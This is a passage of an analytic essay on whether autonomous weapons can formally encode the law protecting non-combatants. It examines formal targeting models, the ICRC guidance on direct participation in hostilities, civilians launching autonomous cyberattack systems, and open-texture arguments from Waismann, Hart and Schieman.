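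That is a fair argument about weighing harms, but distinction has a different place in the law. *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, by Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, presents an earlier version of the model and quotes the protocol's requirement that attackers verify that their objectives are neither civilians nor civilian objects. This verification is also a legal test, so by the group's own reasoning a system should run it explicitly.

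In the 2023 model, distinction is a filter. It removes any available decision that would directly attack a protected person or object, such as civilian infrastructure or someone hors de combat (out of the fight through capture, surrender, wounds or sickness). Zurek and colleagues say they assume this function "is granted", although in practice it would need sophisticated recognition of objects and situations. They don't propose a way to build it. The filter passes the remaining decisions to the module that predicts consequences, before any of the five tests begins.

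The 2022 version had no such filter. Its listed modules go straight from the available decisions to their predicted results, even though distinction is among the legal requirements it describes. Adding the filter was an improvement because readers of the later model can see exactly which piece is missing.

Even a perfect filter would not supply everything the model needs. It returns a list of decisions, while the scores for military advantage and civilian welfare depend on the status of everyone whom the attack might harm. The 2022 version gives a simple rule for proportionality. An attack is legal if

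IH / MA ≤ p

where IH is incidental harm to civilians, MA is military advantage, and p is the highest acceptable ratio. Take an attack on the soldier from the earlier example while the farmer is standing close by. With made-up values of 2 for the soldier's military importance, 1 for the farmer's death and 0.4 for p, the ratio is 0.5 and the attack is illegal. If the system mistakes the farmer for a second fighter worth 1, the harm falls to 0, the advantage rises to 3, and the ratio becomes 0. The attack is now legal by a wide margin. The soldier was a lawful target all along, so the distinction filter had no reason to remove the attack.

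Zurek and colleagues regard this scoring as the main technical and moral difficulty of their approach. A commander could supply the scores, a designer could write formulas for them, or a program could learn to predict them from people's ratings of many possible results. All of these would draw on human judgement, but a person who rates a result described as "one civilian dead" relies on the describer's judgement that the dead person was a civilian.

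The formula for proportionality in the 2023 article differs from the earlier one and seems to contain an error. Under it, a decision passes when the military advantage is no greater than p times the score for civilian welfare. If p is 1 and the welfare score is 5, an attack with an advantage of 3 passes, while an attack with the same effect on civilians and an advantage of 10 fails. The rule is meant to do the reverse. The error still supports the group's case for explicit legal tests, because a reader can find it by trying two numbers, whereas no comparable check would reveal that a trained recognizer had learned the wrong concept of a civilian.

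### Aircraft and people

Zurek and colleagues treat some recognition tasks as harder than others. They expect a module for telling military from civilian aircraft to be feasible in the near future, and contrast this with identifying direct participation in hostilities, which removes a civilian's protection from attack for as long as it lasts. The 2022 version, by Kwik and colleagues, used the same aircraft example but gave a broader hard case, which was distinguishing combatants from civilians.

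They give no test results for either kind of recognition, but the contrast is plausible. An aircraft's type and markings are visible and usually stay the same throughout a flight. Direct participation depends on what a person is doing and how the act relates to the fighting, and it can end when he puts down what he is carrying and walks away. A program that recognized every aircraft correctly would offer little evidence that anyone could build the filter for people.

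Armed forces already use autonomous weapons, mostly in the easier cases. According to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), they use them against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, generally where civilians are absent or excluded, and often under human supervision. The paper adds that users are relaxing the limits on where such weapons operate and what they attack, and the ICRC sees a risk that this will erode existing legal limits.

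Kwik and colleagues also connect a weapon to its surroundings. They argue that a system that is very poor at telling military from civilian objects need not be indiscriminate if its designers intend it to operate underwater. This is a sensible reading of the law, and it gives the model a use even without a recognizer for people. But this approach works by choosing places where the predicate "non-combatant" hardly matters. In a village, where the predicate matters a great deal, the model depends on the filter that its designers assumed.

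The group's *Can a Military Autonomous Device Follow International Humanitarian Law?*, a six-page paper from a December 2022 conference, presents a formal model of a system that controls a device's compliance with the law and reports an experimental verification of that system. Two months later, Zurek and colleagues claimed experimental support for only some of their legal tests. They still treated the distinction filter as given, which they presumably would not have done if the experiment had produced one that worked.

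### What the modules ask of a recognizer

Zurek and colleagues criticize Arkin's system because it relies entirely on explicit knowledge, concentrates on morality more than on law, and has no mechanism to connect it with data-driven methods. The last complaint is only partly fair. Arkin's system pairs a class with a certainty value, and a trained classifier could readily supply both, although his group did not build one. The newer model could also use a classifier, but it is more limited in one respect. It attaches probabilities to the results of an attack, but its distinction filter either keeps a decision or removes it. A designer could therefore record that the man by the road is probably a fighter in Arkin's governor, but not in the newer model's filter.

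The designs otherwise have much the same strengths and the same gap. Each works out in detail what follows once a person is classed as a lawful target or a protected person, but neither explains how a machine would determine which he is. Both groups state openly that they take the classification as given, so it would be unfair to call this an oversight, and they have a reasonable defence of working this way.

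The defence of these designs is that dividing a system into modules shows what each part has to do. In the model of Zurek and colleagues, every module has defined inputs and outputs, which they argue helps people understand the difficulties of building such a device. The division also lets a commander delegate some tasks and keep others. An officer could take the place of the distinction filter by choosing the targets, and leave the machine to find the least harmful way of attacking them. The modules can also be checked separately. Kwik and colleagues propose to judge each cognitive module for the device's specific purpose, using statistics such as detection accuracy, and to examine the reasoning modules by formal and legal analysis.

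This defence succeeds for most of the modules. Once its slip is corrected, the formula for the proportionality test defines the inputs, the output, and when the answer is right. For the recognizer, the designs specify only the form of the answer. Arkin's governor needs a class and a number, and the newer model needs a shorter list of decisions. A component that classified everyone with a beard as a "combatant", with a certainty of 0.95, would meet the specification. To reject it, the customer would need a standard for who is a combatant, and neither design contains one. The plan to measure accuracy needs the same standard.

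A later project comes closer to testing recognition. With money from DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, Arkin and colleagues are developing "autonomous readiness levels", scores meant to show commanders how far they can trust a weapon in a given kind of mission. A score of 0 means the proposed use is illegal, 1 means minimal compliance with the law as a military lawyer defines it, and higher numbers mean improvements on that minimum. Letters mark extra ethical abilities, such as deliberately trying to reduce civilian deaths beyond what the law requires. The score depends on the mission's difficulty, the weapon's design and test records, and its behaviour in simulation.

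Such a simulation could expose a bad recognizer, but the project tests recognition without supplying it. As with Lucas's comparison of machines and soldiers, somebody has to decide each figure's status before the examiners can grade the weapon, and here the scenario's writer decides. Any competent writers would agree on the status of a tank crew or a sleeping child, but two military lawyers might well disagree about a man who cooks for an armed group, or who carried ammunition yesterday and is ploughing today.

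## What the law means by a non-combatant

The word "non-combatant" has several meanings, and the treaties rarely use it. In its older sense, a non-combatant is a member of the armed forces whose job is not to fight. The Hague Regulations of 1907, an early code for land warfare, said that armed forces could include both combatants and non-combatants, and gave both the right to be treated as prisoners of war if captured. In this sense, an army cook was a non-combatant but a village baker was not, because he didn't belong to the army.

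Philosophers of war usually use "non-combatant" much more broadly, to mean roughly anyone it is wrong to attack deliberately. Armed forces often use it to mean civilians, as when they call the rescue of their citizens from a dangerous country a "non-combatant evacuation".

The usual treaty term is "civilian". The main treaty, Additional Protocol I of 1977, covers international conflicts and defines "civilian" but not "non-combatant". It uses "non-combatant" in a list of examples of perfidy, which means harming or capturing an enemy by abusing his trust in the law's protection. One example is pretending to have "civilian, non-combatant status". A program that must identify all non-combatants therefore has to start with the definition of "civilian" and then add everyone else whom the law protects.

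### Four articles of the 1977 protocol

Article 50 of the protocol defines a civilian negatively, as Sharkey complained. A civilian is anyone who does not belong to the armed forces or to a few other groups, which include militias fighting for one side and inhabitants who spontaneously take up arms against an invader (a *levée en masse*). Article 43 defines a party's armed forces positively, as all the organized forces, groups and units under a command that is responsible to that party for its subordinates' conduct. They must have an internal disciplinary system, but the definition does not require uniforms.

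Under Article 43, all members of the armed forces except medical personnel and chaplains are combatants, which means that they have the right to take a direct part in hostilities. A cook in a national army is therefore a combatant, and an enemy may attack him even while he is cooking. Melzer (2009), in *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities*, notes that cooks and administrative staff have this right even if their jobs never require them to use it. In this text, which the ICRC published as its own reading of the law, he tries to explain in detail terms that the treaties leave undefined.

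Sharkey paraphrases Article 50 as saying that a civilian is someone who is not a combatant. This is slightly wrong, and the error would matter in a program. An army doctor is not a civilian, because she belongs to the armed forces, but Article 43 excludes her from the combatants too. A programmer who defined "combatant" as "not a civilian" would make her a target, whereas Sharkey's definition would misclassify her as a civilian but still protect her.

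Article 51(3) of Additional Protocol I protects civilians from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". Neither the protocol nor the Geneva Conventions define direct participation.

Article 41 protects a person who is hors de combat, meaning that he is in the enemy's power, clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or cannot defend himself because of wounds or sickness. The protection lasts only while he abstains from hostile acts and doesn't try to escape. The article applies if the attacker recognizes the person's condition or, in the circumstances, should recognize it. Neither of the operators K ("knows") and B ("believes") matches this standard. An attacker who carelessly overlooks the wounded soldier behind the wall breaks the rule whatever he believes, but one who had no reasonable way of noticing the wound may not have broken it. A program would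 need a premise about what an attacker should have noticed.

### Conflicts inside a state

A second protocol of 1977 covers conflicts between a government and organized armed groups. It protects civilians in the same words but does not define them. According to Melzer, a committee of the drafting conference had agreed by consensus to define a civilian as anyone outside the armed forces and the organized armed groups. The conference then dropped the article containing that definition, along with most of the others on the conduct of hostilities, in a last-minute effort to simplify the text.

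Rebels in such a conflict do not have a combatant's legal right to fight, so a government can prosecute a captured rebel for shooting a soldier. This leaves the rebel's legal status unclear. He could be a civilian who has lost his protection because he keeps taking part in the fighting, or he could belong to a separate category, the armed forces of a party that is not a state. Melzer prefers the second reading because, under the first, a party to a war could have an army made up entirely of civilians. He concedes that treaties, state practice and court decisions had not clearly settled the matter.

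The second reading requires somebody to decide who is a member. Domestic law makes a soldier a member of a national army, and he usually has papers to prove it. Maddocks, who examines how the US military handles the problem, points out that armed groups have no equivalent formal basis for membership. Governments have to look at what people do for the group, and those jobs may not correspond to jobs in a regular army.

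The type of conflict can change a person's status. Suppose two states are at war and an armed group is fighting one of them. If the group fights on behalf of the other state and with its agreement, its members belong to that state's armed forces. If it fights independently, Melzer regards its members as civilians under the law of international conflicts, unless the fighting is serious enough to count as a separate, non-international conflict. The agreement can be tacit, and international law has not settled how much control makes a state responsible for a group. The status of the man by the road may therefore depend on an understanding between his commander and a foreign government.

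### The protected class as a formula

The prohibition now needs a time as well as a person:

∀x ∀t (NC(x, t) → F attack(x, t))

The protected class is then:

NC(x, t) ↔ [Civ(x, t) ∧ ¬DPH(x, t)] ∨ HdC(x, t) ∨ MR(x, t)

A person x is a non-combatant at time t if x is a civilian who is not directly participating in hostilities at t, or if x is hors de combat or one of the protected medical or religious personnel at t. Every Casualty's *Victim status* also lists relief workers, peacekeepers and journalists as specially protected, but most of them are civilians and so already fall under the first condition.

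The time index is necessary because people can gain and lose non-combatant status. A soldier firing at noon does not qualify as a non-combatant. He becomes one if he throws down his rifle and raises his hands a minute later, but loses that status if he then tries to run back to his unit. A classifier's label can therefore be correct when it is produced and wrong by the time the robot uses it.

Each term in the formula has a definition of its own. For an international conflict, these are:

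1. Civ(x, t) ↔ ¬Forces(x, t) ∧ ¬Levée(x, t)
2. DPH(x, t) ↔ ∃a [Does(x, a, t) ∧ Harm(a) ∧ Direct(a) ∧ Nexus(a)]
3. HdC(x, t) ↔ [InPower(x, t) ∨ Surrenders(x, t) ∨ Incapacitated(x, t)] ∧ ¬Hostile(x, t) ∧ ¬Escapes(x, t)
4. MR(x, t) ↔ [Medical(x, t) ∨ Religious(x, t)] ∧ ¬Harmful(x, t)

In an internal conflict, the first line would instead exclude members of the state's forces and of organized armed groups. The second line uses the ICRC's three tests, which are not in the treaties.

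A definition helps a program when its terms are easier to apply than the term it defines. Defining "triangle" as a figure with three straight sides helps because a program can count sides. The four lines above help much less.

To apply Forces, the program has to determine whether a group is organized and whether its commander answers to a party to the conflict. Levée covers only people who carry their arms openly, respect the laws of war and had no time to form regular units, so the program must determine how much time the villagers had. Surrenders requires a clear expression of intention, and how an attacker recognizes one is a separate problem. Incapacitated applies to a wounded soldier only if he is incapable of defending himself, which is hard to determine if he has a shattered leg and a pistol within reach.

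Medics may be the easiest non-combatants to recognize because they usually wear an emblem, but they lose their protection if they commit hostile or harmful acts outside their humanitarian function. Carrying a gun is not necessarily such an act. The protocol's rules on medical aircraft, for example, allow the crew light weapons to defend themselves and their patients. A program therefore has to determine why a medic is firing before it can classify her.

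### Three tests for direct participation

The ICRC developed its tests after five meetings between 2003 and 2008, each with 40 to 50 legal experts. The conclusions are the ICRC's own and do not bind states. An act counts as direct participation only if it passes all three tests.

The first test, the threshold of harm, concerns the harm an act is likely to cause, whether or not the act succeeds. Any likely harm to a party's military operations or capacity is enough, however small, and the person need not be armed. Tapping the high command's telephones and clearing the enemy's mines both meet the threshold. An act with no military effect meets it only if it is likely to kill or injure protected people or destroy protected objects. Refusing to act as an informer does not count as harm.

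Direct causation requires the act to bring about the harm in one causal step. Because soldiers usually fight in teams, an act also counts if it is an integral part of a concrete and coordinated tactical operation that directly causes the harm. The person who marks the target for a drone strike takes a direct part, although somebody else fires the missile. Melzer treats planting a roadside bomb as direct and assembling one in a workshop as indirect. It doesn't matter whether the harm could have happened without the act. People who deliver food to an army remain protected, although the army can't fight without it. One of several lookouts at an ambush loses protection even if the others could have managed without him.

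The belligerent nexus requires that the act have the specific aim of causing the harm in support of one party and to the detriment of another. Refugees who crowd a road and hold up an army have no such aim, but civilians who crowd it to help insurgents escape do, although an overhead camera might record the same scene in both cases. A villager who shoots a soldier to stop him looting or killing also remains protected, because the villager is acting in self-defence against an unlawful attack.

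Melzer insists that the aim must be judged from the act, not from anyone's state of mind, since soldiers cannot read motives in a split second. He allows exceptions for people who don't know they are taking part, such as a driver unaware of a bomb in his vehicle. Being forced to take part is generally not an exception, even for a child. So if the law protects the children in Sharkey's example, who are made to carry empty rifles, it is probably because an empty rifle is unlikely to cause the required harm, not because they were forced.

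The tests also determine who belongs to an armed group. In Melzer's account, a member is someone with a "continuous combat function", a lasting role in the group that involves direct participation in hostilities. A recruit whom the group has trained and equipped to fight has this function even before his first attack. People who recruit, train, finance or make propaganda for the group do not, and neither do those who smuggle or repair its weapons outside specific operations. They remain civilians unless they also take a direct part in hostilities. A member loses protection for as long as he keeps the function, even while asleep, and regains it when he leaves for good.

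On this reading, a man whose only job for an armed group is cooking is a civilian, and an enemy may not attack him.

### Objections to the guidance

One objection to the answer about the cook is that a cook in the national army does the same work and is a lawful target. Melzer himself argues that the law should not give armed groups a large operational advantage over regular armies, or the armies will lose respect for it. He uses this argument to explain why fighters in a group should not regain protection between attacks, but it applies to cooks as well. A practical reason for his rule is that a looser test of membership would expose relatives and sympathizers to attack, because armed groups, unlike armies, often have no uniforms or membership lists.

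Critics have also objected to the test of direct causation. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (Saito, Godsoe and Phan, 2026) reports that the legal scholar Michael Schmitt found its requirement of "one causal step" underspecified even for traditional cases. There is no standard way to count these steps. For example, planting a bomb and assembling one both cause harm only if something else happens later. The ICRC's experts could not agree whether building improvised bombs or missiles for an armed group might sometimes count as preparation for a specific attack. Melzer defends a strict test because a looser one, such as "materially facilitating harm", would remove protection from much of the population of a country at war. This is a good reason to limit what counts as direct causation, but it doesn't give a programmer a precise limit to encode.

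Other experts thought the threshold of harm too loose. They feared that soldiers would read "adversely affecting" military operations as permission to kill civilians without military need. The experts also disagreed about civilians who voluntarily shield a military target. Melzer distinguishes between a woman who physically obstructs infantry by hiding two gunmen behind her robe and people who stand on a building to deter an air strike. He regards the people on the building as still protected, because they can't stop the bomb and hinder the attacker only by adding to the civilian deaths the attacker must take into account.

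The most controversial part of the guidance is Melzer's argument that an attacker may use no more force than is actually necessary against someone who has lost protection. His example is an unarmed civilian who sits in a restaurant and telephones target information to an air force. If the other side firmly controls the area, its soldiers may be able to arrest him safely. Some of the experts accepted lethal force only where capture was impossible, and others denied that the laws of war contain any duty to capture. If Melzer is right, the rule ∀x (C(x) → P attack(x)) is too simple even for people the program has classified correctly, because killing a lawful target may still be unlawful in the circumstances.

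### Doubt and the American manual

Under Article 50, an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must consider him one. This rule covers doubt about status but doesn't mention doubt about conduct, such as whether a known civilian is helping with an ambush or walking past it. Melzer applies the presumption to both kinds of doubt, and his experts agreed that a civilian who might be a legitimate target must receive the benefit of the doubt.

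On Melzer's reading, the rule requires an attacker to be as certain as he can reasonably be, given the available intelligence, the urgency, and the harm that a wrong decision could do to his own forces or to civilians. It does not require the certainty that a criminal court would demand. The law sets no numerical threshold, so a programmer who wanted one would have to choose it.

The United States has not ratified Additional Protocol I, and for years its Department of Defense rejected a presumption of civilian status. The original 2015 edition of the department's Law of War Manual stated that under customary law "no legal presumption of civilian status exists for persons or objects" (quoted in *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, 2023, on Articles of War, a blog from the US Military Academy at West Point). The department updated the manual at the end of July 2023, and according to Lawless (2023),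 the revised version recognizes the presumption for decisions about targets. Another contributor to Articles of War calls the change a reversal of a longstanding American position.

Some military lawyers disliked the presumption. One objects in Articles of War that targeting almost always involves doubt, so legal advisers must now tell commanders to presume that a target is a civilian but cannot say how much certainty would overcome the presumption. All the military practitioners he consulted reacted unfavourably. But Michael Meier, a senior Army adviser on the law of war, wrote in the same series that the presumption already reflected American practice. Another Articles of War post examines his evidence, which includes military doctrine about "positive steps and precautions". A duty to take precautions is not obviously a presumption, since a careful attacker can still be in doubt after taking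 them. When it announced the update, the Department of Defense referred to "good-faith assessments of the information available at the time", a phrase that does not specify how certain an attacker must be.

The objection about certainty is fair, but it applies to any rule about doubt, including Article 50. Without a presumption, the lawyer would still have to tell the commander how sure to be before firing. For a program, the presumption at least settles what follows once a case counts as doubtful, though not how much uncertainty makes it doubtful.

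### The ammunition driver

Melzer considers it almost certain that a civilian driving a truckload of shells to an active firing position at the front line is taking a direct part in hostilities, because the delivery is an integral part of the fighting. A driver who takes shells from a factory to a port, for shipment to a storehouse in the war zone, is still a protected civilian.

Both journeys pass the first test, since the shells are likely to harm the enemy eventually, and the belligerent nexus may well be the same too. They differ only in causation. DPH(driver, t) changes from false to true somewhere between the factory and the gun, but the guidance describes only the two ends of that route. Courts have had to judge cases in between. Melzer cites a US military commission that in 2007 stressed how close in time and distance a vehicle carrying two surface-to-air missiles was to ongoing combat.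 Israel's High Court had earlier referred to driving ammunition to the place from which fighters will use it. The two formulas could give different results for a depot some distance behind the front.

The truck is a lawful target on either journey. The driver's status still matters, because a protected driver's probable death counts as civilian harm in the proportionality test. A program would need data on whom he works for, as well as where he is going, to determine that status. A soldier driving the truck is a combatant wherever he is going, and a man whose regular job in an armed group is to supply its guns during battles may be a lawful target even at home.

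### The farmer who fights at night

Suppose the man by the road spends his days ploughing and has taken part in several ambushes after dark. If he is a civilian who joins in now and then, he loses protection each time he sets out for an ambush and regains it after the journey back, once he has put away his weapon and returned to other activities. If the long object on his shoulder is a rifle and he is walking home from an ambush at dawn, he is still taking part, but he is protected again by the time he is ploughing at noon.

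Soldiers call this the "revolving door" and, understandably, tend to dislike it. Melzer defends it as "an integral part, not a malfunction" of the law. He argues that past attacks do not reliably predict what a civilian will do next, and that soldiers cannot tell which of the people in the fields have fought repeatedly and intend to fight again. If soldiers were allowed to attack on that basis, they would inevitably kill people who had done nothing.

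If the farmer instead has a continuous combat function, an enemy may attack him at noon. Nothing in the field distinguishes the two cases, because the difference is his relationship with the group. Melzer accepts repeated participation as a sign of membership when the circumstances indicate a lasting role, but not as a reason to attack a civilian between hostile acts. This distinction is coherent but hard to apply, since the evidence may consist largely of the same ambushes in both cases.

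Israel's High Court reached a different result in 2006. It treated members of independent Palestinian groups as civilians, but held that a person has no protection during the short rests between a chain of attacks if he has made such an organization his home, because each rest is preparation for the next attack. On this view, the farmer can be both a civilian and a lawful target at noon. The court and Melzer might well agree about most individual farmers, but a programmer could not write one definition of DPH that satisfied both.

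Experts at the meetings suggested that forces responding to an attack, who usually lack intelligence about the people in front of them, should rely on what those people are doing and respond only while the hostile act lasts. Under this suggestion, forces that plan an operation using solid intelligence about a person's role can attack him at other times. A patrolling robot that relies on its own camera would lack such intelligence and could at most establish what the farmer is doing now.

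### The civilian who launches an AI system

The June 2026 paper by Saito and colleagues concerns civilians who use AI to help them attack an enemy's computers. Its background is the war in Ukraine, where a volunteer "IT Army" attracted about 300,000 subscribers on Telegram within weeks of the 2022 Russian invasion. Saito and colleagues assume that the attacks pass the tests of harm and belligerent nexus, and ask only about causation.

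Saito and colleagues describe three cases. In the first, a volunteer uses a language model to draft an attack script, edits it and runs it himself. In the second, an AI agent proposes each step of an attack and a person approves it. Both fit existing law, because a person carries out or authorizes the acts that cause harm. In the third, a civilian tells a system of several agents to find and exploit weaknesses in the network of a Russian military logistics provider, starts it, and leaves it to run unattended. Over the next hours or days, the system chooses which machines to attack, writes the code and adapts to the defences. Nobody has documented a volunteer doing this in Ukraine, but Saito and colleagues consider the technical barrier low.

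Saito and colleagues argue that the third case fails both versions of the causation test. Many steps separate the launch from the harm. A landmine also acts long after someone lays it, but it carries out that person's decision, while the AI system makes new ones. The launch is also not part of a coordinated operation in the way the drone strike is, because no other people are involved and the operation's details don't exist yet. By default, the civilian's act would count as indirect participation, as weapons research does, and the enemy could not lawfully attack him. They think this result applies the guidance correctly but is a bad one.

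The problem is real, but the guidance may be more flexible than they allow. Melzer counts loading bombs onto an aircraft for an attack as direct participation even if the crew will choose the target only during the flight. An operation can therefore be concrete enough before anyone has fixed its details. People make the later choice in his example, but weapons research is usually treated as indirect because somebody else must still decide to use the weapon, and in the present case the civilian has already made that decision.

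Saito and colleagues propose a scale for how much of an attack the person specified in advance. At level 1 he names the target, the method and every step, and at level 5 he states only an objective. They place their third case at level 5, where they think the law fails. But the civilian in that case names a particular logistics provider, which looks more like level 4, where the system selects targets within a scope the person has set. They consider the law strained but still workable at that level. The discrepancy shows that the scale would be hard to apply, even to a case its inventors wrote.

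If the launch counts as direct participation, the formula still needs a point at which participation ends. For computer attacks that require no travel, Melzer limits the loss of protection to the execution of the act and the preparations that are part of it. The civilian may launch the software in a second, and it may go on attacking for three days. If participation ends with the launch, he is protected while his attack continues, but if it lasts as long as the software runs, he is a lawful target even while he sleeps. The same problem arises when someone lays a mine and goes home, and the guidance implies that he regains protection once he has returned to other activities. Saito and colleagues report that the experts behind the *Tallinn Manual*, a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, could not agree whether participation in repeated attacks is continuous or stops between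 them.

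## Why no list of conditions or visible signs settles who is protected

A treaty conference could settle the case of the civilian who launches an AI system by adding a clause about it, and a programmer could then add the clause to the formula for DPH. But philosophers of language and law have given good reasons to doubt that enough clauses of this kind would make the definition complete. Even with a complete definition, it would be hard to observe who meets it, because a person's legal status depends on membership, purpose and timing, while sensors detect shapes, movements and signals.

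### Cases that nobody foresaw

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the term "open texture" in his 1945 paper *Verifiability*. He imagined a creature that looks and behaves like a cat but later grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. The usual definition of "cat" doesn't settle whether this creature is one, because nobody who uses the word has had to consider such an animal. We could extend the definition to cover it, but another unforeseen case would always be possible.

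Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. A vague word such as "heap" already has borderline cases, which people could remove by agreeing on a number of grains. "Gold" is hardly vague, but it has open texture because chemists would not know what to call a metal that passed every test for gold and also gave off a new kind of radiation. "Triangle" has no open texture because mathematicians define it completely.

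The law on direct participation is both vague and open-textured. It is vague about a man driving a truckload of shells, who is clearly protected near the factory and clearly taking part near the gun, with no clear boundary in between. A treaty could draw a line 20 kilometres from the fighting, which would be arbitrary, but a program could apply it. The law is open-textured about a civilian who launches an AI system, because the drafters of 1977 had no reason to consider a tool that would choose its own targets for days. A new clause could treat the launch as participation, but it would not settle the status of a person who started such a system for another purpose and did nothing when it began to attack an army's network.

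The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart brought the idea into law with the example of a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule plainly covers an ordinary car, but it may or may not cover bicycles, roller skates or a toy car with an electric motor. Hart called the plain cases the core of the rule and the uncertain ones its penumbra. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he gave two reasons why no legislator can remove the penumbra. Legislators can't foresee every combination of facts, and so they haven't settled what they want in the cases they didn't foresee. A council that banned vehicles to keep the park quiet may never have weighed quiet against the pleasure of children with electric toy cars.

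Hart's point about unsettled aims implies that whoever decides whether the civilian at the computer has lost his protection must choose between sparing people who do not fight and letting an army stop an attack on its network. Existing law does not settle that choice, so a programmer who fills the gap in the rule on direct participation in hostilities (DPH), perhaps without noticing it, is making law about whom an army may kill.

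Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher, thought Hart had oversimplified even the core. He asked whether the rule would stop local patriots from mounting a working Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is as much a vehicle as any other, but few people would think the council had meant to exclude it. If Fuller is right, people need to know what a rule is for even when its words clearly apply.

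### Schieman's three difficulties

Hart and Fuller were arguing about a single word, but according to Schieman (2024), in *LAWS and the Law*, a machine that followed the laws of war would have to cope with the variety of legal rules, the meaning of legal terms, and how the rules depend on each other. Schieman, who works at the US Military Academy, thinks people underestimate these difficulties because they follow rules so easily themselves, but he doesn't claim that the difficulties can't be overcome.

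He calls the variety of rules the heterogeneity problem. A computer instruction such as "if the value is 1, write 0 and move the tape right" specifies one condition and the response to it. The castling rule in chess permits a move, and it binds only people who want to play chess. A moral principle such as "treat people with respect" applies to countless situations without mentioning any of them. Legal rules fall at various points between these extremes, and some permit while others restrict. Children learn early that a parent's order differs from a rule in a game, but a programmer has to represent the difference explicitly.

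This is probably the least serious of the three difficulties for the prohibition on attacking non-combatants. Deontic logic already separates permissions from prohibitions, and Arkin's governor records the type and origin of each constraint. The generality of some rules remains a problem, but it is mostly a matter of what their words mean.

Schieman's semantic problem concerns words such as "reasonable", "necessary" and "proportionate". Article 57(4) of the 1977 protocol requires forces at sea or in the air to take "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses. Depending on how high the standard of reasonableness is, this rule could be very restrictive or restrict hardly anything. He cites psychological research that found people judge reasonableness by social norms and context, so the word's meaning may differ between communities.

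He also describes trying to state a rule for his son. "Don't hit people" means something like "never hit a person unless they are physically harming you", but that version doesn't cover stopping a blow before it lands or how hard to hit back. The exception "unless it is strictly necessary" covers those cases but restores the vagueness he was trying to remove. The word "should" in the protocol's rule on people who are hors de combat is vague in the same way.

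The global reasoning problem arises because lawyers seldom apply a rule alone. The Hague Regulations of 1907 forbid killing enemies "treacherously". A US Army manual of 1956 interprets this as a ban on assassination and on offering a reward for an enemy "dead or alive", which is hard to infer from the treaty's wording alone. A program that stored only the treaty text would lack the accepted interpretation, which can also change over time.

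Schieman's other example concerns who may be attacked. The first Geneva Convention of 1949 establishes the red cross and red crescent as markings for medical personnel and vehicles. He reports that rules of engagement in counter-insurgency operations have often allowed soldiers to fire on unmarked civilian vehicles that seemed to be giving life-saving care, because such vehicles were often used to recover weapons and intelligence after a fight. Schieman thinks this is legally justifiable, since the vehicles lacked the protected markings, but that it conflicts with the purpose of the Convention's rule.

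His legal reasoning here seems to overlook that a civilian's car needs no emblem to be protected. Soldiers would need a reason to attack it other than the missing emblem, such as evidence that the people inside were taking part in the fighting. A program could easily make the same mistake. If its only rule about vehicles were "hold fire if there is an emblem", and it permitted anything not forbidden, it would treat every unmarked ambulance as a target. The example therefore supports his claim that the rules have to be read together, though not in the way he intended.

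Schieman takes seriously the objection that commanders may not care whether a machine follows the law, in the sense of being guided by it, as long as its actions comply. A person typing alone in an office complies with the law against murder without thinking about it, and a machine trained on examples of lawful conduct could perhaps comply without containing any legal rules. He replies that such a machine would at best learn something close to the ban on attacking civilians. It might learn a ban with exceptions, and because trained systems are opaque, no one could be sure. He adds that these systems do badly on cases unlike their training data, but the technology is changing fast, and he concedes that larger models may acquire new abilities. His doubt about which rule the machine has learned does not depend on how well it handles unfamiliar cases.

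### Definitions made of more symbols

A program could store the whole protocol, with every accepted interpretation, and still have nothing that connects the symbol Civ to the man by the road. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named this the symbol grounding problem in 1990. He imagined someone who knows no Chinese trying to learn it from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Each entry leads only to more characters he doesn't understand, so he can't learn what any of them mean unless some are connected to something other than symbols.

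The formula for the protected class works like that dictionary. Its definitions may help a lawyer, who already knows what an army is, but they only give the program more symbols.

Harnad's solution was to connect basic names to the senses. A system that can recognize horses and stripes by sight can learn that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and it will then recognize the first zebra it sees. "Rifle", "man" and "raised hands" could get their meaning this way, because a camera can detect all three. Building Forces from such parts seems much harder, because no arrangement of men and rifles amounts to a commander who answers to a party to the conflict.

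A program could connect Forces to an army's records instead of to a camera. But an enemy keeps its personnel files secret, so the attacker has to rely on what its sensors can detect.

### What a partial rule can settle

Lawyers apply open-textured words every day, and the law still works. Hart himself thought that most rules have a core large enough to guide conduct without constant argument. A robot designer could likewise write rules for the clear cases, such as a sleeping infant or a soldier firing a machine gun, and refer the rest to a person. Bringsjord and his colleagues proposed something similar for cases where their robot finds no proof.

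In *Targeting people*, a paper for the British organization Article 36, Brehm (2019) observes that states generally accept the rules on attacks even though many theoretical questions about them remain open. An incomplete formalization could still be cautious if it included the presumption that protects people of doubtful status.

This reply answers the claim that a machine needs a complete definition before it can apply a rule. It is less successful against the worry about unforeseen cases, because the program must detect that a case is unclear before it can refer it to anybody. The term "clear case" has an open texture too. Waismann's creature passes for an ordinary cat until it starts to grow, and a novel case in war may look just like a familiar one. A court can also hear arguments about a hard case and correct its mistakes on appeal, whereas a robot that wrongly treats a case as clear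 may have killed someone before any lawyer learns of the case.

Some critics go further and argue that rules can't be separated from judgement even in easy cases. *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction* (Suchman, 2016), a briefing paper for diplomats discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva, argues that military rules, unlike rules in the AI sense, always need interpretation in a specific situation. *Double Elevation* calls for a law of war "irreducible to algorithm" that has room for subjectivity, emotion and imagination.

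Open texture does not support such a broad conclusion. Once a robot has the premise that it is looking at a sleeping infant, it can conclude without imagination that it may not attack. The anthropologist Suchman makes a stronger argument about how anyone arrives at that premise. She argues that the law presupposes situational awareness, which a soldier uses to work out what is in front of him before any rule applies.

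### Five signs and their exceptions

In *The Compatibility of Autonomous Weapons with the Principle of Distinction*, the legal scholar Elliot Winter (2020) divides distinction into observation, recognition, and judgement based on awareness of the situation. In the case of the man by the road, observation yields a sufficiently clear image of him, recognition identifies the object on his shoulder as a rifle, and judgement determines what the rifle implies about his status.

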